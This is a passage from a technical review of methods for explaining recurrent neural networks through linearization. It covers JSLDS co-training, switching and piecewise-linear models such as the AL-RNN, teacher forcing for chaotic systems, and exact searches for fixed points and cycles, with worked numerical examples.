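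For context-dependent integration, a vanilla network with 128 units received two streams of noise, called motion and color, and a constant signal indicating which stream to add up. In each context, the JSLDS switched among expansion points along a line, giving two line attractors that never existed at the same time. One eigenvalue was 1, and the modes for the others decayed quickly. The left eigenvector for the eigenvalue of 1, which Smith and colleagues call the selection vector, aligned strongly with the relevant stream and was nearly orthogonal to the irrelevant one, so only samples from the relevant stream had much lasting effect on the network's state. Smith and colleagues expected this solution from earlier work on the task.

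Smith and colleagues analysed recordings of 202 neurons from a monkey reaching through mazes. The recordings covered 2,296 trials and 108 reaching conditions, with 180 time steps per trial. The analysis used LFADS, a model that infers a starting state for each trial and then generates the neurons' firing rates with a recurrent network. Smith and colleagues replaced the usual generator with a 100-unit GRU and its JSLDS. The expansion points varied slightly, but the eigenvalues and eigenvectors were the same at every step of every trial, so a single linear system was enough for all conditions.

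They checked this against jPCA, an established method for finding rotations in neural activity. Four of the five leading planes of rotation in the JSLDS resembled the first four jPCA planes, and the four rotation frequencies agreed closely. Because the JSLDS used the same set of matrices throughout, the reaching data support the linear description of the generator but do not test the switching.

### When the explained network is a different one

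In the memory task, co-training produced a different mechanism from ordinary training. A GRU trained in the ordinary way had a stable fixed point for each combination of bits and saddles between them, as Sussillo and Barak had found. The co-trained GRU had marginally stable points in both places. When Smith and colleagues started co-training from the weights of a trained standard GRU, its fixed points also became marginally stable, so starting from a network's weights is not enough to preserve its mechanism. In the other two experiments, ordinary training and co-training led to much the same fixed points.

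Networks that store the same bit can recover from a disturbance at different speeds. At the attractors of tanh(2h), a small push shrinks by about five sixths in one step. If the recurrent weight is 1.01 instead of 2, the push takes about 35 steps to shrink by half. The marginally stable GRU probably corrects errors in its memory directions similarly slowly. An eigenvalue of 0.975, at the lower edge of the range that Smith and colleagues report, leaves 53% of a push after 25 steps.

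Path attributions change too. Rearranging the JSLDS update gives

a_t = J_rec(e_t) a_(t-1) + [I − J_rec(e_t)] e_t + J_inp(e_t) (x_t − x*),

where I is the identity matrix. Unrolling it produces a term for the initial state, one for each input and one for each expansion point. Suppose that a pulse sets the one-bit memory to its upper attractor, where the slope is 0.17. After five more steps the pulse's term has shrunk to less than 0.02% of its original size, and the expansion-point terms supply almost the whole state. Yet without the pulse, the bit would have kept its old value. The pulse acts by determining which expansion points the model uses afterwards, and its own term does not include that effect. With a slope of 0.98, the pulse's term keeps about 90% of its size. Someone who co-trains a memory network and then computes the contributions of past inputs may therefore find lasting contributions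 that co-training itself created.

Co-training is a reasonable choice when the goal is to obtain a network that can be analysed, since there is no existing network to match. It also suits neuroscience models such as LFADS, where the recurrent network is itself a hypothesis about the recorded activity, although the penalty biases the model towards dynamics that are close to linear around fixed points. Smith and colleagues suggest that this bias might improve robustness and generalization, but say that larger studies would be needed to establish this.

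If the goal is to explain a particular trained network, the analyst has to show that the co-trained network uses the same mechanism. Equal task performance is weak evidence, since networks with stable points and networks with marginally stable ones can both solve the memory task. Comparing fixed points, as Smith and colleagues did, is a stronger check, but it can still miss differences. In the integration task, the two networks had basically the same solution, but the eigenvalues of the standard network tended to have larger imaginary parts. Freezing F and training only E would avoid the problem, and the remaining error would indicate how well switching between linearizations describes the original network.

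Co-training can be more informative when it fails than when it succeeds. If the approximation stays poor even though F is free to change, switching around fixed points is probably a bad description of how such a network can solve the task. A good approximation shows only that some network can solve the task this way.

### Learning Jacobians without changing the network

Other methods fit a model to the activity of a trained network without changing its weights. *Convergent neural dynamical systems for task control*, for example, fits linear state-space models to the hidden activity of recurrent networks, partly because fixed points can be hard to find in networks driven by input. But a model that reproduces the activity may still have the wrong Jacobians, because trajectories give little information about how the state would respond to a push in a direction it doesn't normally take.

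Eisen, Ostrow and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing control between interacting subsystems with deep Jacobian estimation*, addressed this problem with JacobianODE, which trains a neural network to output the Jacobian at any state. Integrating the Jacobian along a line between two states gives the difference between their rates of change, which the method uses to predict the trajectory. A second loss term constrains the Jacobian in the other directions. The integral of a true Jacobian around any closed loop is zero, so this term penalizes nonzero integrals around loops through randomly chosen data points.

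JacobianODE was tested on a 128-unit network trained to remember two colors and report whichever one a later cue selected. It predicted the network's trajectories about as well as a standard alternative, a neural differential equation. But with 5% noise in the training data, its estimated Jacobians had an average error of 166.8, compared with 294.4 for the alternative. The error is the square root of the summed squared errors over all entries of the matrix.

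The estimates were good enough to control the network. Half of its units formed a "visual" area that received the colors, and the other half formed a "cognitive" area that produced the answer. Eisen and colleagues used the estimated Jacobians to calculate inputs to the visual area that would make the network give a chosen wrong answer. This worked nearly as well as with the true Jacobians and much better than with the other methods' estimates. Automatic differentiation gives the exact Jacobians of an artificial network with known weights, so the method is most useful for brains and other systems that can only be recorded. The experiment is also relevant to the JSLDS, whose approximation regularizer compares states rather than responses to perturbations. A small relative error along the trajectory therefore does not show that the model's matrices predict the effects of interventions.

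### Newer switching models

Recent switching models mostly describe recordings, where no original network is available. *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (Hu, Zoltowski and colleagues, 2024) introduces the gpSLDS, the closest successor to the recurrent SLDS among these models. The gpSLDS is designed to correct two of the recurrent SLDS's faults. Near the boundary between two regimes, a recurrent SLDS can flip back and forth and produce oscillations that are not in the data. The usual fitting methods also give no measure of uncertainty about the dynamics.

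The gpSLDS blends its regimes smoothly. Its dynamics have the form

f(h) = Σ_j π_j(h) (A_j h + b_j),

where f is the rate of change of the state, and the weights π_j(h) are positive and sum to 1. Deep inside a region one weight is close to 1 and the dynamics are nearly affine. A temperature parameter sets how gradually the weights change at a boundary. The model puts a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, on f, so fitting it yields both an estimate of the dynamics and an uncertainty at every state.

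Hu and colleagues first simulated 50 neurons driven by two opposite rotations that merged smoothly at a boundary. The gpSLDS recovered the boundary and the fixed points more accurately than a recurrent SLDS, which oscillated near the boundary. The team then reanalysed recordings of 104 neurons in a mouse's hypothalamus during encounters with two intruders. An earlier study had fitted a recurrent SLDS to these data and found an approximate line attractor that corresponded to an aggressive state. The gpSLDS assigned a high probability to slow points in the same region, which supports the earlier finding. Its predictions were about as good as its competitors' up to 500 steps ahead. Beyond that, it did better than the recurrent SLDS and slightly worse than a more flexible Gaussian process without linear regimes.

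The method would be hard to apply to the full state of a trained recurrent network, because its memory use grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. Hu and colleagues report difficulty fitting more than three. Smooth blending also makes the sum over paths inexact near a boundary, where the weights change with the state they multiply. *Modeling Neural Activity with Conditionally Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) avoids this by letting the matrices depend only on observed experimental conditions. The sum over paths is then exact for a given sequence of conditions, as it is in the input-switched network of Foerster and colleagues, but the state no longer affects which matrices apply.

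Decomposed models build a new matrix at each step instead of choosing from a fixed set. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) for learning the latent components* (Mudrik, 2022) proposed building it as a weighted sum of a few matrices from a shared dictionary. The model can then describe a gradual change of speed by changing one coefficient, where a switching model might need several regimes. The original version assumed a single fixed point at the origin, and noise in one step's coefficients carried over to the next. *Probabilistic Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems for Robust Discovery of Latent Neural Dynamics* (Chen, Mudrik and colleagues, 2024) treats the coefficients probabilistically and adds an offset that varies over time.

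The offset has to be restricted. Chen and colleagues prove that if the offset can vary freely at every step and the fit penalizes large matrices, then in the best solution the matrix that describes the change of state is zero and the offset accounts for all movement. The model then reproduces the trajectory perfectly but provides no information about its dynamics. They avoid this by allowing the offset to capture only slow trends.

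Even in a well-restricted model, different combinations of hidden states and regimes may fit the same recordings equally well but imply contradictory dynamics. *End-to-End Identifiable and Consistent Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions that rule this out for a broad class of recurrent switching models. The conditions include that regimes tend to persist and that they produce clearly different transitions. The data then determine the regimes up to their labels, and the hidden state up to an invertible affine map. Such a map mixes the units, so it can preserve the eigenvalues of a linear regime while changing every path from one unit to another.

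## Building and training a piecewise-linear network

A piecewise-linear recurrent network (PLRNN) needs no linearization because its update is already affine (linear plus a constant) within each region of state space. Its units apply the ReLU, max(0, u), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so the same affine map applies until some unit crosses zero. The state alone determines which map applies, so there is no need to infer a switch or choose an expansion point.

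Researchers use PLRNNs mostly for *dynamical systems reconstruction*. They train the network on measurements of a system, such as a heart or a brain, and want the network to behave like that system when it runs on its own. The affine maps describe the trained network exactly, but how well they describe the measured system depends on the training, which is difficult when the system is chaotic.

### From the PLRNN to the AL-RNN

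Durstewitz (2016), in *A State Space Approach for Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, fitted networks of the form

h_t = A h_(t-1) + W max(0, h_(t-1) − θ) + s_t + noise

to recordings of neurons. The diagonal matrix A holds each unit's linear effect on itself, W holds the connections between units, θ is a set of thresholds and s_t is a known input. The fitting method, expectation-maximization, alternates between estimating the hidden states and estimating the parameters. It can fail to converge here, because a change in the parameters can move states into other regions and make the data less likely. For 19 neurons from rats performing a working-memory task, a network with five units captured the essential dynamics.

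A single ReLU bends only once, so a strongly curved system may require many units. In *Tractable Dendritic RNNs for Reconstructing Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Brenner, Hess and colleagues (2022) replaced each unit's ReLU with a linear spline, which can bend several times because it is a weighted sum of ReLUs with different thresholds. This gave better reconstructions with fewer units and parameters. A later variant, the shallow PLRNN, passes the state through a hidden layer of H ReLUs at each step.

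These designs reduce the number of units but can still leave very many regions. Each on-off pattern of the ReLUs defines one region, so a plain PLRNN with M units has 2^M regions, or about a million for 20 units. For a shallow PLRNN with an M-dimensional state and H hidden units, *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) gives an upper limit equal to the number of ways to choose at most M of the H units. With a three-dimensional state and 50 hidden units, the limit is 20,876.

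The *almost-linear RNN* (AL-RNN) of Brenner and colleagues limits the regions directly. Its update is

h_t = A h_(t-1) + W φ(h_(t-1)) + b,

where φ applies a ReLU to only the last P of the M units and leaves the others unchanged. The linear units give the state enough dimensions to represent parts of the system that nobody measured, and they create no regions.

### Fixing the on-off pattern

To name the region that contains a state, write 1 for each ReLU unit that is positive and 0 for each one that is not. This binary code is the region's *symbol*. Let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every linear unit, followed by the P digits of the symbol. Inside the region φ(h) equals D h, so the update becomes

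h_t = (A + W D) h_(t-1) + b.

Switching a ReLU off replaces its column of W with zeros, but A still carries the unit's own value forward. P ReLUs give 2^P symbols, so a trajectory can visit at most 2^P regions, however many linear units the network has.

A network with a single ReLU unit can show what such maps do together. With A = 1.8, W = −3.6 and b = 1, the next state is 1 + 1.8h if h is negative and 1 − 1.8h if h is positive. Both formulas give 1 at h = 0, so the update is continuous. In the one-bit memory, by contrast, the prediction jumped when the nearest fixed point changed.

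Either map would drive almost every state to infinity if it applied everywhere, but together they keep the state between −0.8 and 1. Starting from 0.3, the network produces 0.46, 0.172, 0.690, −0.243 and 0.563, and from almost every starting value the sequence never settles or repeats. The network is a form of the tent map, a standard example of chaos.

Once the sequence of symbols is known, every step has a known matrix, and the final state is an exact sum of terms for the initial state, the constants and any inputs. But a different starting state or input can produce a different sequence of symbols, and so a different product of matrices. With P = 2, ten steps allow 4^10 sequences, or about a million. The exact sum therefore describes one run, as it does in a transformer with frozen attention patterns.

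### Why gradients explode on chaotic data

In a chaotic system, small differences between states grow exponentially even though the states stay within bounds. The one-unit network multiplies a small difference by 1.8 at each step, so after twelve steps an error of 0.001 grows to about 1.

The same growth disrupts training. Gradient descent needs the derivatives of late states with respect to early ones, which are products of recurrent Jacobians. Here each Jacobian is 1.8 or −1.8, so the product has a magnitude of about 357 after ten steps and 3 × 10²⁵ after a hundred. The average growth per step in the logarithm of this magnitude is the largest Lyapunov exponent, here ln 1.8 ≈ 0.59. A bounded system with a positive exponent is chaotic. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) concludes that gradients inevitably explode when the target system is chaotic, and that special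 architectures or constraints cannot easily prevent this. Keeping the magnitude of every slope below 1 would stop the gradients from exploding, but the network could then no longer be chaotic.

*Sparse teacher forcing* limits the growth of derivatives during training. Every τ steps, the training program replaces the network's state with one inferred from the data, and the network runs freely in between. The inferred state does not depend on earlier states, so the chain of derivatives ends at each replacement. In the one-unit network, forcing every five steps limits the growth to a factor of about 19.

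Brenner and colleagues used *identity teacher forcing*. The first N units of the AL-RNN, which are all linear, are its predictions of the N measured quantities. Every τ steps, after computing the prediction error, the program overwrites these units with the measurements. For the Lorenz system, it overwrites three of 20 units. The other 17 keep their values and affect the loss only through later predictions.

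If the interval τ is too short, the network learns to predict only a few steps ahead and gets little training on the consequences of its own errors. If τ is too long, the gradients explode. Brenner and colleagues used intervals of 7 to 20 steps, depending on the data, and *Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) still forces AL-RNNs every 16 steps.

*Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (2023) blends the two states instead of replacing one with the other:

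forced state = (1 − α) × network state + α × data state.

With α = 0 there is no forcing, and with α = 1 the data state replaces the network's. Each blend multiplies the derivatives by 1 − α. In the one-unit network, an α of about 0.44 or more at every step keeps the derivatives from growing, because 0.56 × 1.8 is about 1. Researchers turn off any form of forcing after training, and the network then generates its trajectories on its own.

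### Measuring a reconstruction

Brenner and colleagues compared long-run statistics, typically from trajectories of 100,000 steps, instead of using squared error, the usual test of a forecast. Squared error is of little use over long horizons because even a perfect copy of a chaotic system soon diverges from the original if its starting state is slightly wrong.

Their measure of geometry, D_stsp, compares where the two systems spend their time. It divides the space of measurements into bins and computes

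D_stsp ≈ Σ_k p_k ln(p_k / q_k),

where p_k is the share of the true trajectory in bin k and q_k is the share of the generated one. A perfect match gives zero. If the true system spends half its time in each of two bins and the model splits its time 80 to 20, the result is 0.22. For three measured quantities they used 30 bins per dimension, or 27,000 in total. The number of bins grows exponentially with the dimension, so they used only eight per dimension for a five-dimensional recording.

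The second measure, D_H, compares the timing of the two series using the Hellinger distance between their smoothed power spectra, which show how much of the variation occurs at each frequency. It ranges from 0 for identical spectra to 1 for spectra that do not overlap. Two series can match on both measures and still have different dynamics. For example, reversing a series in time changes neither the time spent in each bin nor the power spectrum.

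Brenner and colleagues also compared largest Lyapunov exponents for some systems. This is a useful additional check because they kept the version of the network with the lowest D_stsp from each training run, which favors models that do well on that score.

The AL-RNN remained competitive despite its limited number of ReLUs. On the Lorenz system, its median D_stsp was 0.34 with 360 parameters, compared with 0.26 for a shallow PLRNN of similar size and 0.46 for an LSTM with 1,188 parameters. On a heartbeat recording, its score of 3.0 was the best of the methods tested; the shallow PLRNN scored 4.3 and the LSTM 15.2.

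### What teacher forcing distorts

Teacher forcing corrects a network's state every few steps during training, but the trained network is meant to run without correction. Herz, Durstewitz and Koppe (2026) examined the consequences of this mismatch in *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes*. Ordinary Bayesian inference multiplies a prior over the parameters by the likelihood of the data. Generalized Bayesian inference replaces the likelihood with exp(−β × loss), where β is a positive scale factor, so it can use any loss, including the teacher-forced one. With the teacher-forced loss, the resulting distribution over parameters differs from the one given by the free-running model's likelihood.

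The two distributions can imply very different certainty about the parameters. Certainty depends on the curvature of the objective, which is how sharply it worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. Identity teacher forcing calculates this curvature along only the symbol sequence that the forced run follows. Near a boundary, several sequences may explain the data about equally well. A likelihood averages over them, and uncertainty about which one occurred reduces the curvature.

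To measure the difference, Herz and colleagues added random noise to the states, measurements and ReLU switching of trained AL-RNNs. On Lorenz data, the total curvature under teacher forcing was about 10 to 1,000 times that of the likelihood, and the gap tended to widen as the symbols became more uncertain. The excess was confined to a minority of directions in parameter space, so error bars based on the forced loss can be far too narrow for some combinations of parameters.

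Fine-tuning on the likelihood made the dynamics worse. Herz and colleagues took 12 AL-RNNs trained with teacher forcing and fine-tuned them to make short windows of data more probable, using five window lengths. The fit to held-out windows improved, but D_stsp got worse, and the error in the largest Lyapunov exponent went from near zero to strongly negative, meaning the networks had become too stable. Teacher forcing is a poor guide to how certain the parameters are, but it reproduced the long-run behavior better than this more conventional statistical objective.

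### Choosing the number of ReLUs

Brenner and colleagues chose P, the number of ReLUs, by training networks with the same number of units but different values of P and looking for the point beyond which more ReLUs brought little improvement. As a check, they also let training determine P. Each unit applied max(αu, u) with a learned slope α, and a penalty pushed every α towards 1, where the unit is linear. Both methods gave P = 2 for the Lorenz system.

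The Lorenz system is a three-variable model of atmospheric convection whose trajectory circles one of two lobes and switches between them irregularly. With two ReLUs, the AL-RNN used three of its four regions, one for each lobe and one for the area between them. The Rössler system has only one nonlinear term, and one ReLU (P = 1) with two regions was enough to model it. Both results agree with the smallest piecewise-linear versions that mathematicians had constructed by hand. Across 20 training runs, the regions covered nearly the same parts of the attractor and allowed the same transitions, whereas in standard PLRNNs the assignment of regions varied strongly from run to run.

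Linear units can't substitute for missing ReLUs. Adding linear units did not improve the Lorenz reconstruction with P = 1, but it helped up to a point with P = 2. Performance also doesn't always improve as P increases, since the Lorenz scores sometimes became slightly worse at P = 3.

A model with the smallest adequate P reproduces how the parts of an attractor connect, but not its exact shape or timing. To capture the shape accurately, Brenner and colleagues increased P to 10 in the Rössler model, which reduced D_stsp to 0.08 and D_H to 0.06. Most of the extra regions covered the part of the attractor where the system is most nonlinear. The best P therefore depends on whether the aim is a simple account of the transitions or a faithful simulation.

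### Heartbeats and brain scans

Brenner and colleagues also applied the method to two kinds of human recording for which no equations were available. The table gives their settings for the smaller models.

| Data | Units (M) | ReLUs (P) | Steps between forcings | Regions used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rössler system | 20 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Lorenz system | 20 | 2 | 16 | 3 |
| Electrocardiogram | 100 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
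| Functional MRI | 100 | 3 | 7 | 8 |

Adding delayed copies of the signal expanded the single-channel electrocardiogram to five dimensions. The AL-RNN's largest Lyapunov exponent was 1.96 per second, close to the reference value of 2.19. One region covered the rising phases of the signal, another covered the falling phases, and the third coincided with the Q wave, the brief dip just before the main spike of a heartbeat. This assignment recurred in other successful reconstructions.

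The MRI data were harder to model. They consisted of activity in 20 brain regions while people performed three cognitive tasks, with only 360 time points per person. Networks with three ReLUs often produced reasonably realistic activity, but two ReLUs were too few to reproduce the long-run patterns.

Brenner and colleagues tested whether the four regions of a network with two ReLUs corresponded to the three tasks and a fourth stage of rest and instruction. They added a decoder that predicted the stage from the two ReLU units, and kept overwriting the readout units with data every seven steps. After finding the best match between regions and stages, they identified the correct stage from the region alone 78% of the time, averaged over ten people.

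Although nothing in the decoder forces the stages to line up with the regions, training it pushes the stages apart in the plane of the two ReLU units, whose signs define the four regions. The continued overwriting also means that the result concerns a network under constant correction. The alignment shows that an AL-RNN can organize brain activity by task in this setting, but it is weaker evidence that the brain itself switches between four linear regimes.

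### Signs of a failed reconstruction

Good short-term forecasts with the wrong long-run statistics are a warning sign. *The Dynamic-Probabilistic Consistency Gap in Chaotic Surrogate Modeling* (Herz, Pals and colleagues, 2026) explains how a probabilistic objective can cause this. A likelihood rewards predictions close to the data but penalizes a wide spread. In a chaotic system, forecasts several steps ahead should have a wide spread, because the dynamics amplify small uncertainties. Training can reduce the penalty by making the network less chaotic, a failure the paper calls *core collapse*.

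In a demonstration on a noisy tent map, the best slope was lower than the true one when the objective scored forecasts made without intermediate corrections. Using each new measurement to correct the state before the next prediction recovered the true slope. The problem comes from practical approximations rather than the likelihood itself. These approximations treat the spread as Gaussian and calculate it from local linearizations.

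A model can also forecast well by copying. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, studied this in a model with so few parameters that they could analyze it completely. They obtained it by simplifying DynaMix, a pretrained model with about 10,000 parameters that combines several AL-RNNs. Given an excerpt from a time series, the simplest version finds the point c in the excerpt nearest to its current state, looks up the point c′ that came next, and computes

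h_t = α (h_(t-1) − c) + c′.

The model can be chaotic when α is above 1, but not when α = 0, because it then repeats part of the excerpt and always ends in a cycle. Hemmer and colleagues found that training for accurate predictions often led to this copying, whereas choosing the parameters by D_stsp recovered chaotic behavior.

A model that visits many regions may be accurate but hard to interpret. The Rössler model with ten ReLUs visited 45 of its 1,024 possible regions, and four of them contained 80% of the trajectory, which is still manageable. It is more worrying if the number of visited regions keeps rising with P, or if the regions cover different parts of the attractor after each training run.

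Training can also become unreliable when P is small. *From Redundancy to Minimality* (Tamura and Tanaka, 2026) derives a lower limit on P from the number of fixed points a model must reproduce. Under mild conditions, an affine map has only one fixed point, so Q fixed points need at least Q regions, which requires P ≥ ⌈log₂ Q⌉. The Lorenz system's three fixed points require P ≥ 2, and the eight attractors of a three-bit memory require P ≥ 3. If the memory network must also reproduce the saddles that Sussillo and Barak found, the total rises to 26 fixed points, which require P ≥ 5.

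Training can fail even when the network meets this limit. Tamura and Tanaka studied chaotic systems with three to five scrolls, a four-winged attractor, and two- and three-bit memories. In some cases, training directly at the smallest possible P rarely found a working network, even though one existed. They had more success when they trained a larger network and then removed ReLUs. A poor result at small P may mean either that the network is too simple or that training missed a solution. Repeating training from several random initializations helps to distinguish the two.

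### PLRNNs in continuous time

A PLRNN that moves in fixed steps is awkward to fit to measurements taken at irregular intervals. Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, instead let the same expression give the state's rate of change:

dh/dt = A h + W φ(h) + b.

Inside a region, the network follows a linear differential equation with the matrix A + W D. If that matrix is invertible and diagonalizable, the solution is a constant plus a sum of exponentials, one for each eigenvalue. While the state stays in the region, the program can calculate it at any time directly from this formula, and can do so for all the required times in parallel. A general neural differential equation instead requires a numerical solver that advances in small steps.

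The formula holds only until one of the ReLU units reaches zero and the trajectory leaves the region. The crossing time generally has no closed formula, so Brändle and colleagues wrote a search algorithm that finds the earliest crossing. The program then switches to the next region's formula and continues. For training, they obtain the derivative of the crossing time from the condition that the unit equals zero at that moment. This fails in the rare case that the trajectory touches the boundary without crossing it, so they discard the gradient there.

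Fixed points remain easy to calculate, because setting the rate of change to zero gives one linear equation per region. But the state after a fixed interval is no longer always an affine function of the starting state. For example, a unit with A = −1, W = 2 and b = 1 that starts at h_0 between −1.7 and 0 rises, crosses zero at a time that depends on h_0, and then follows a different equation. After one unit of time, its state is e/(1 − h_0) − 1. Starting from −1 gives 0.36 and starting from 0 gives 1.72, so an affine map would take the midpoint, −0.5, to 1.04, but the actual result is 0.81. Knowing the order of the regions is therefore not enough to write the state as an exact sum over paths, because the time spent in each region also depends on the starting state.

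### Why a good fit does not identify the mechanism

Someone who wants to explain a trained GRU could record its outputs and fit an AL-RNN to them, as one would with a heartbeat recording. Even an excellent fit would not show how the GRU works, because different networks can produce the same outputs. For example, one network might halve a stored value at each step, add the input and output the result. A second network might have two units that each halve their own stored value and add half of the input, and output the sum of the two. If all stored values start at zero, the two networks give equal outputs for every input, so no amount of output data can distinguish them. But silencing the first network's storage unit reduces its output to zero, whereas silencing one of the second network's units only halves its output.

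The PLRNN's hidden states are also ambiguous. Durstewitz notes that with a linear readout, the data determine them at most up to an invertible linear map. The AL-RNN fixes the meaning of its readout units, but these do not include the ReLU units that define its regions.

Agreement between training runs shows only that the data and training procedure lead reliably to the same description, not that the original system has the same regions. The Lorenz and Rössler equations are smooth and contain no region boundaries, so the boundaries in those models belong to the AL-RNN. Brenner and colleagues also ran model-recovery experiments, training new AL-RNNs on data generated by a trained AL-RNN. The new models again used three regions every time. These experiments differ from approximating a GRU because the source was itself an AL-RNN.

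This problem does not arise when the AL-RNN is the network to be explained. *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs* trains AL-RNNs directly on sequence tasks, so their regions are part of how they perform those tasks. When an AL-RNN is fitted to another kind of network, matching that network's hidden states as well as its outputs rules out some alternatives, but the AL-RNN's Jacobians may still be wrong, as in other models fitted to recorded activity.

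## Reading a mechanism from linear regions

Each region of a PLRNN has a known affine map, so an analyst can calculate the network's fixed points exactly by solving linear equations. Sussillo and Barak had to search for fixed points numerically and choose a tolerance for what counted as fixed. The exact calculation also finds cycles, in which the network repeats a sequence of states. In networks with few regions, researchers have used these calculations and the transitions between regions to work out how a network gates inputs, stores sequences and switches between rules. In networks with many regions, a full list of the regions can take more space to write down than the weights.

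### From symbols to a transition graph

For an AL-RNN with the update h_t = A h_(t-1) + W φ(h_(t-1)) + b, the procedure has six steps:

1. Run the network on typical inputs, or freely if it has none, and list the symbols it visits.
2. For each symbol, form the region's matrix F = A + W D, where D holds the on-off pattern, and solve (I − F) h* = b. The solution is the region's candidate fixed point. If the network has a constant input, add its effect to b first.
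3. Keep the candidate only if its own ReLU units have the signs that the symbol requires. Otherwise it lies in another region, where a different map applies, and the network would not stay there.
4. Find the eigenvalues of F for each fixed point that remains. The point is stable if all of them have magnitudes below 1.
5. To find a cycle of k states, choose a sequence of k symbols, combine the k maps into one affine map, and solve for its fixed point. Keep the cycle only if all k states match their symbols.
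6. Draw a graph with one node for each visited symbol and one arrow for each transition that occurred.

*Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) calls a rejected candidate *virtual*. Step 2 fails if I − F has no inverse. The equation then has either no solution or infinitely many, and an exact line attractor is an example of the second case.

The transition graph shows the order in which the network uses its regions, which a list of fixed points does not. But an arrow means only that some state made that transition. The graph can have arrows from region 1 to region 2 and from region 2 to region 3 even if no single run goes through all three.

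### A one-unit example

The network

h_t = 0.5 h_(t-1) + w max(0, h_(t-1)) + 1

has one ReLU unit and therefore two regions. The slope is 0.5 when the state is negative and 0.5 + w when it is positive. The table gives the candidates for two values of w.

| w | Region | Slope | Candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Negative | 0.5 | 2 | Rejected, because 2 is positive |
| −1 | Positive | −0.5 | 0.667 | Stable fixed point |
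| −2 | Negative | 0.5 | 2 | Rejected, because 2 is positive |
| −2 | Positive | −1.5 | 0.4 | Unstable fixed point |

With w = −1, the network settles at 0.667. Starting from −4, its states are −1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on. While the state is negative, it still moves toward the rejected candidate fixed point at 2. Its distance to 2 halves at each step, from 6 to 3 to 1.5, until the state crosses zero and the other map applies.

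With w = −2, any displacement from 0.4 changes sign and grows by half at each step. No stable fixed point remains, so we look for a cycle. Suppose the ReLU is on at one step and off at the next. A positive state p then goes to 1 − 1.5p, and from there to 1.5 − 0.75p. Setting this equal to p gives p = 0.857, and the state after it is −0.286. These signs match the assumed on and off steps, so the cycle is real. The product of the two slopes is −1.5 × 0.5 = −0.75, so a disturbance shrinks by a quarter each time around and the cycle is stable. The sequences "on, on" and "off, off" only give the fixed point at 0.4 and the virtual one at 2 again.

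Starting from 0.5, this network passes through 0.25, 0.625, 0.0625 and 0.906 before it first goes negative and approaches the cycle. A graph of the whole run therefore includes an arrow from the positive region to itself. Discarding the start of the run leaves only the two arrows of the cycle.

The behavior changes at w = −1.5, where the slope in the positive region is −1. At this value, the network maps any state h between 0 and 1 to 1 − h, so every such state except 0.5 belongs to a two-cycle. The network settles at a point if w is slightly higher and oscillates if w is slightly lower, although the two regions stay the same.

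A genuine fixed point may also lie far from the states a network normally visits. The chaotic one-unit network of the previous section, with slopes of 1.8 and −1.8, has fixed points at −1.25 and 0.357. Both are unstable, as are all the network's cycles. The network often visits the negative region, but on its attractor the state never falls below −0.8. The fixed point at −1.25 matters only as the boundary below which the state diverges to minus infinity.

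### Searching too many regions

A network with M ReLU units has 2^M regions, and a search for k-cycles has to consider about 2^(Mk) symbol sequences. With ten ReLUs there are 1,024 candidate fixed points, which a computer can check almost instantly, but about a billion candidate 3-cycles. Checking only the regions that the recorded runs visited takes much less computation, but it can miss attractors and saddles elsewhere.

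Eisenmann and colleagues wrote a heuristic search called SCYFI ("Searcher for Cycles and Fixed points"). It starts from a random symbol sequence and solves for the candidate. If the candidate is virtual, the search uses the candidate's signs as the next guess, and after too many failures it restarts from a new random sequence. In the one-unit network with w = −1, a first guess of "off" gives the candidate 2. This is positive, so the second guess is "on", which gives the real fixed point at 0.667.

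In tests on two-unit networks, the number of sequences that Eisenmann and colleagues had to try grew roughly linearly with cycle length, whereas in an exhaustive search it would grow exponentially. They also built larger networks with one known fixed point. The amount of searching needed in these networks depended on the eigenvalues, but in realistic cases it grew at most polynomially with the number of units. With enough restarts the search almost surely succeeds, though a run that stops finding new cycles does not prove that the list is complete.

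They also applied SCYFI to a PLRNN with six state variables and 20 hidden ReLUs, trained on the membrane voltage of a rodent neuron. The neuron's repeated spiking corresponded to a stable 39-cycle. An exhaustive search would have had to check 2^780 sequences of 39 on-off patterns.

The search is fast enough to repeat during training, which can show why the loss suddenly jumps. In the one-unit network, the fixed point in the positive region is at 1/(0.5 − w). As w rises towards 0.5, the fixed point moves to infinity and the map's slope there approaches 1. At w = 0.49 the fixed point is at 100, and the derivative of its position with respect to w is 10,000. Eisenmann and colleagues prove that the loss gradient grows without limit whenever a stable fixed point or cycle disappears in this way. In one such event during the neuron model's training, the model's states diverged and it lost the spiking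 it had already learned.

Restricting a network's connections can make a complete search for fixed points feasible. Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, studied networks whose N × N weight matrix has a low rank R, which confines the state to R dimensions. Each ReLU boundary cuts this smaller space once, which limits the number of regions as in a shallow PLRNN. Here the limit is the number of ways to choose at most R of the N units. A network with 100 units and rank 2 has at most 5,051 reachable regions, compared with about 10³⁰ on-off patterns. Solving one small linear system for each region finds every fixed point.

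Pals and colleagues compared this method with SCYFI on a rank-2 network that stored an angle and had 17 fixed points. Given the same number of matrix inversions, SCYFI generally missed some of the fixed points. SCYFI could be faster on other networks, because its speed depends on the network's dynamics. The complete search needs much more computation as the rank grows, since at rank 12 the upper limit on the number of regions for 100 units is above 10¹⁵.

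A low rank may be enough if the model includes noise. On a 64-channel EEG recording, Pals and colleagues used a noisy network with three dimensions to match the accuracy of a deterministic model that needed 16. The fixed points of such a network describe its dynamics without the noise. The method also needs a network that is low-rank from the start, so it does not help explain an existing network with full-rank weights.

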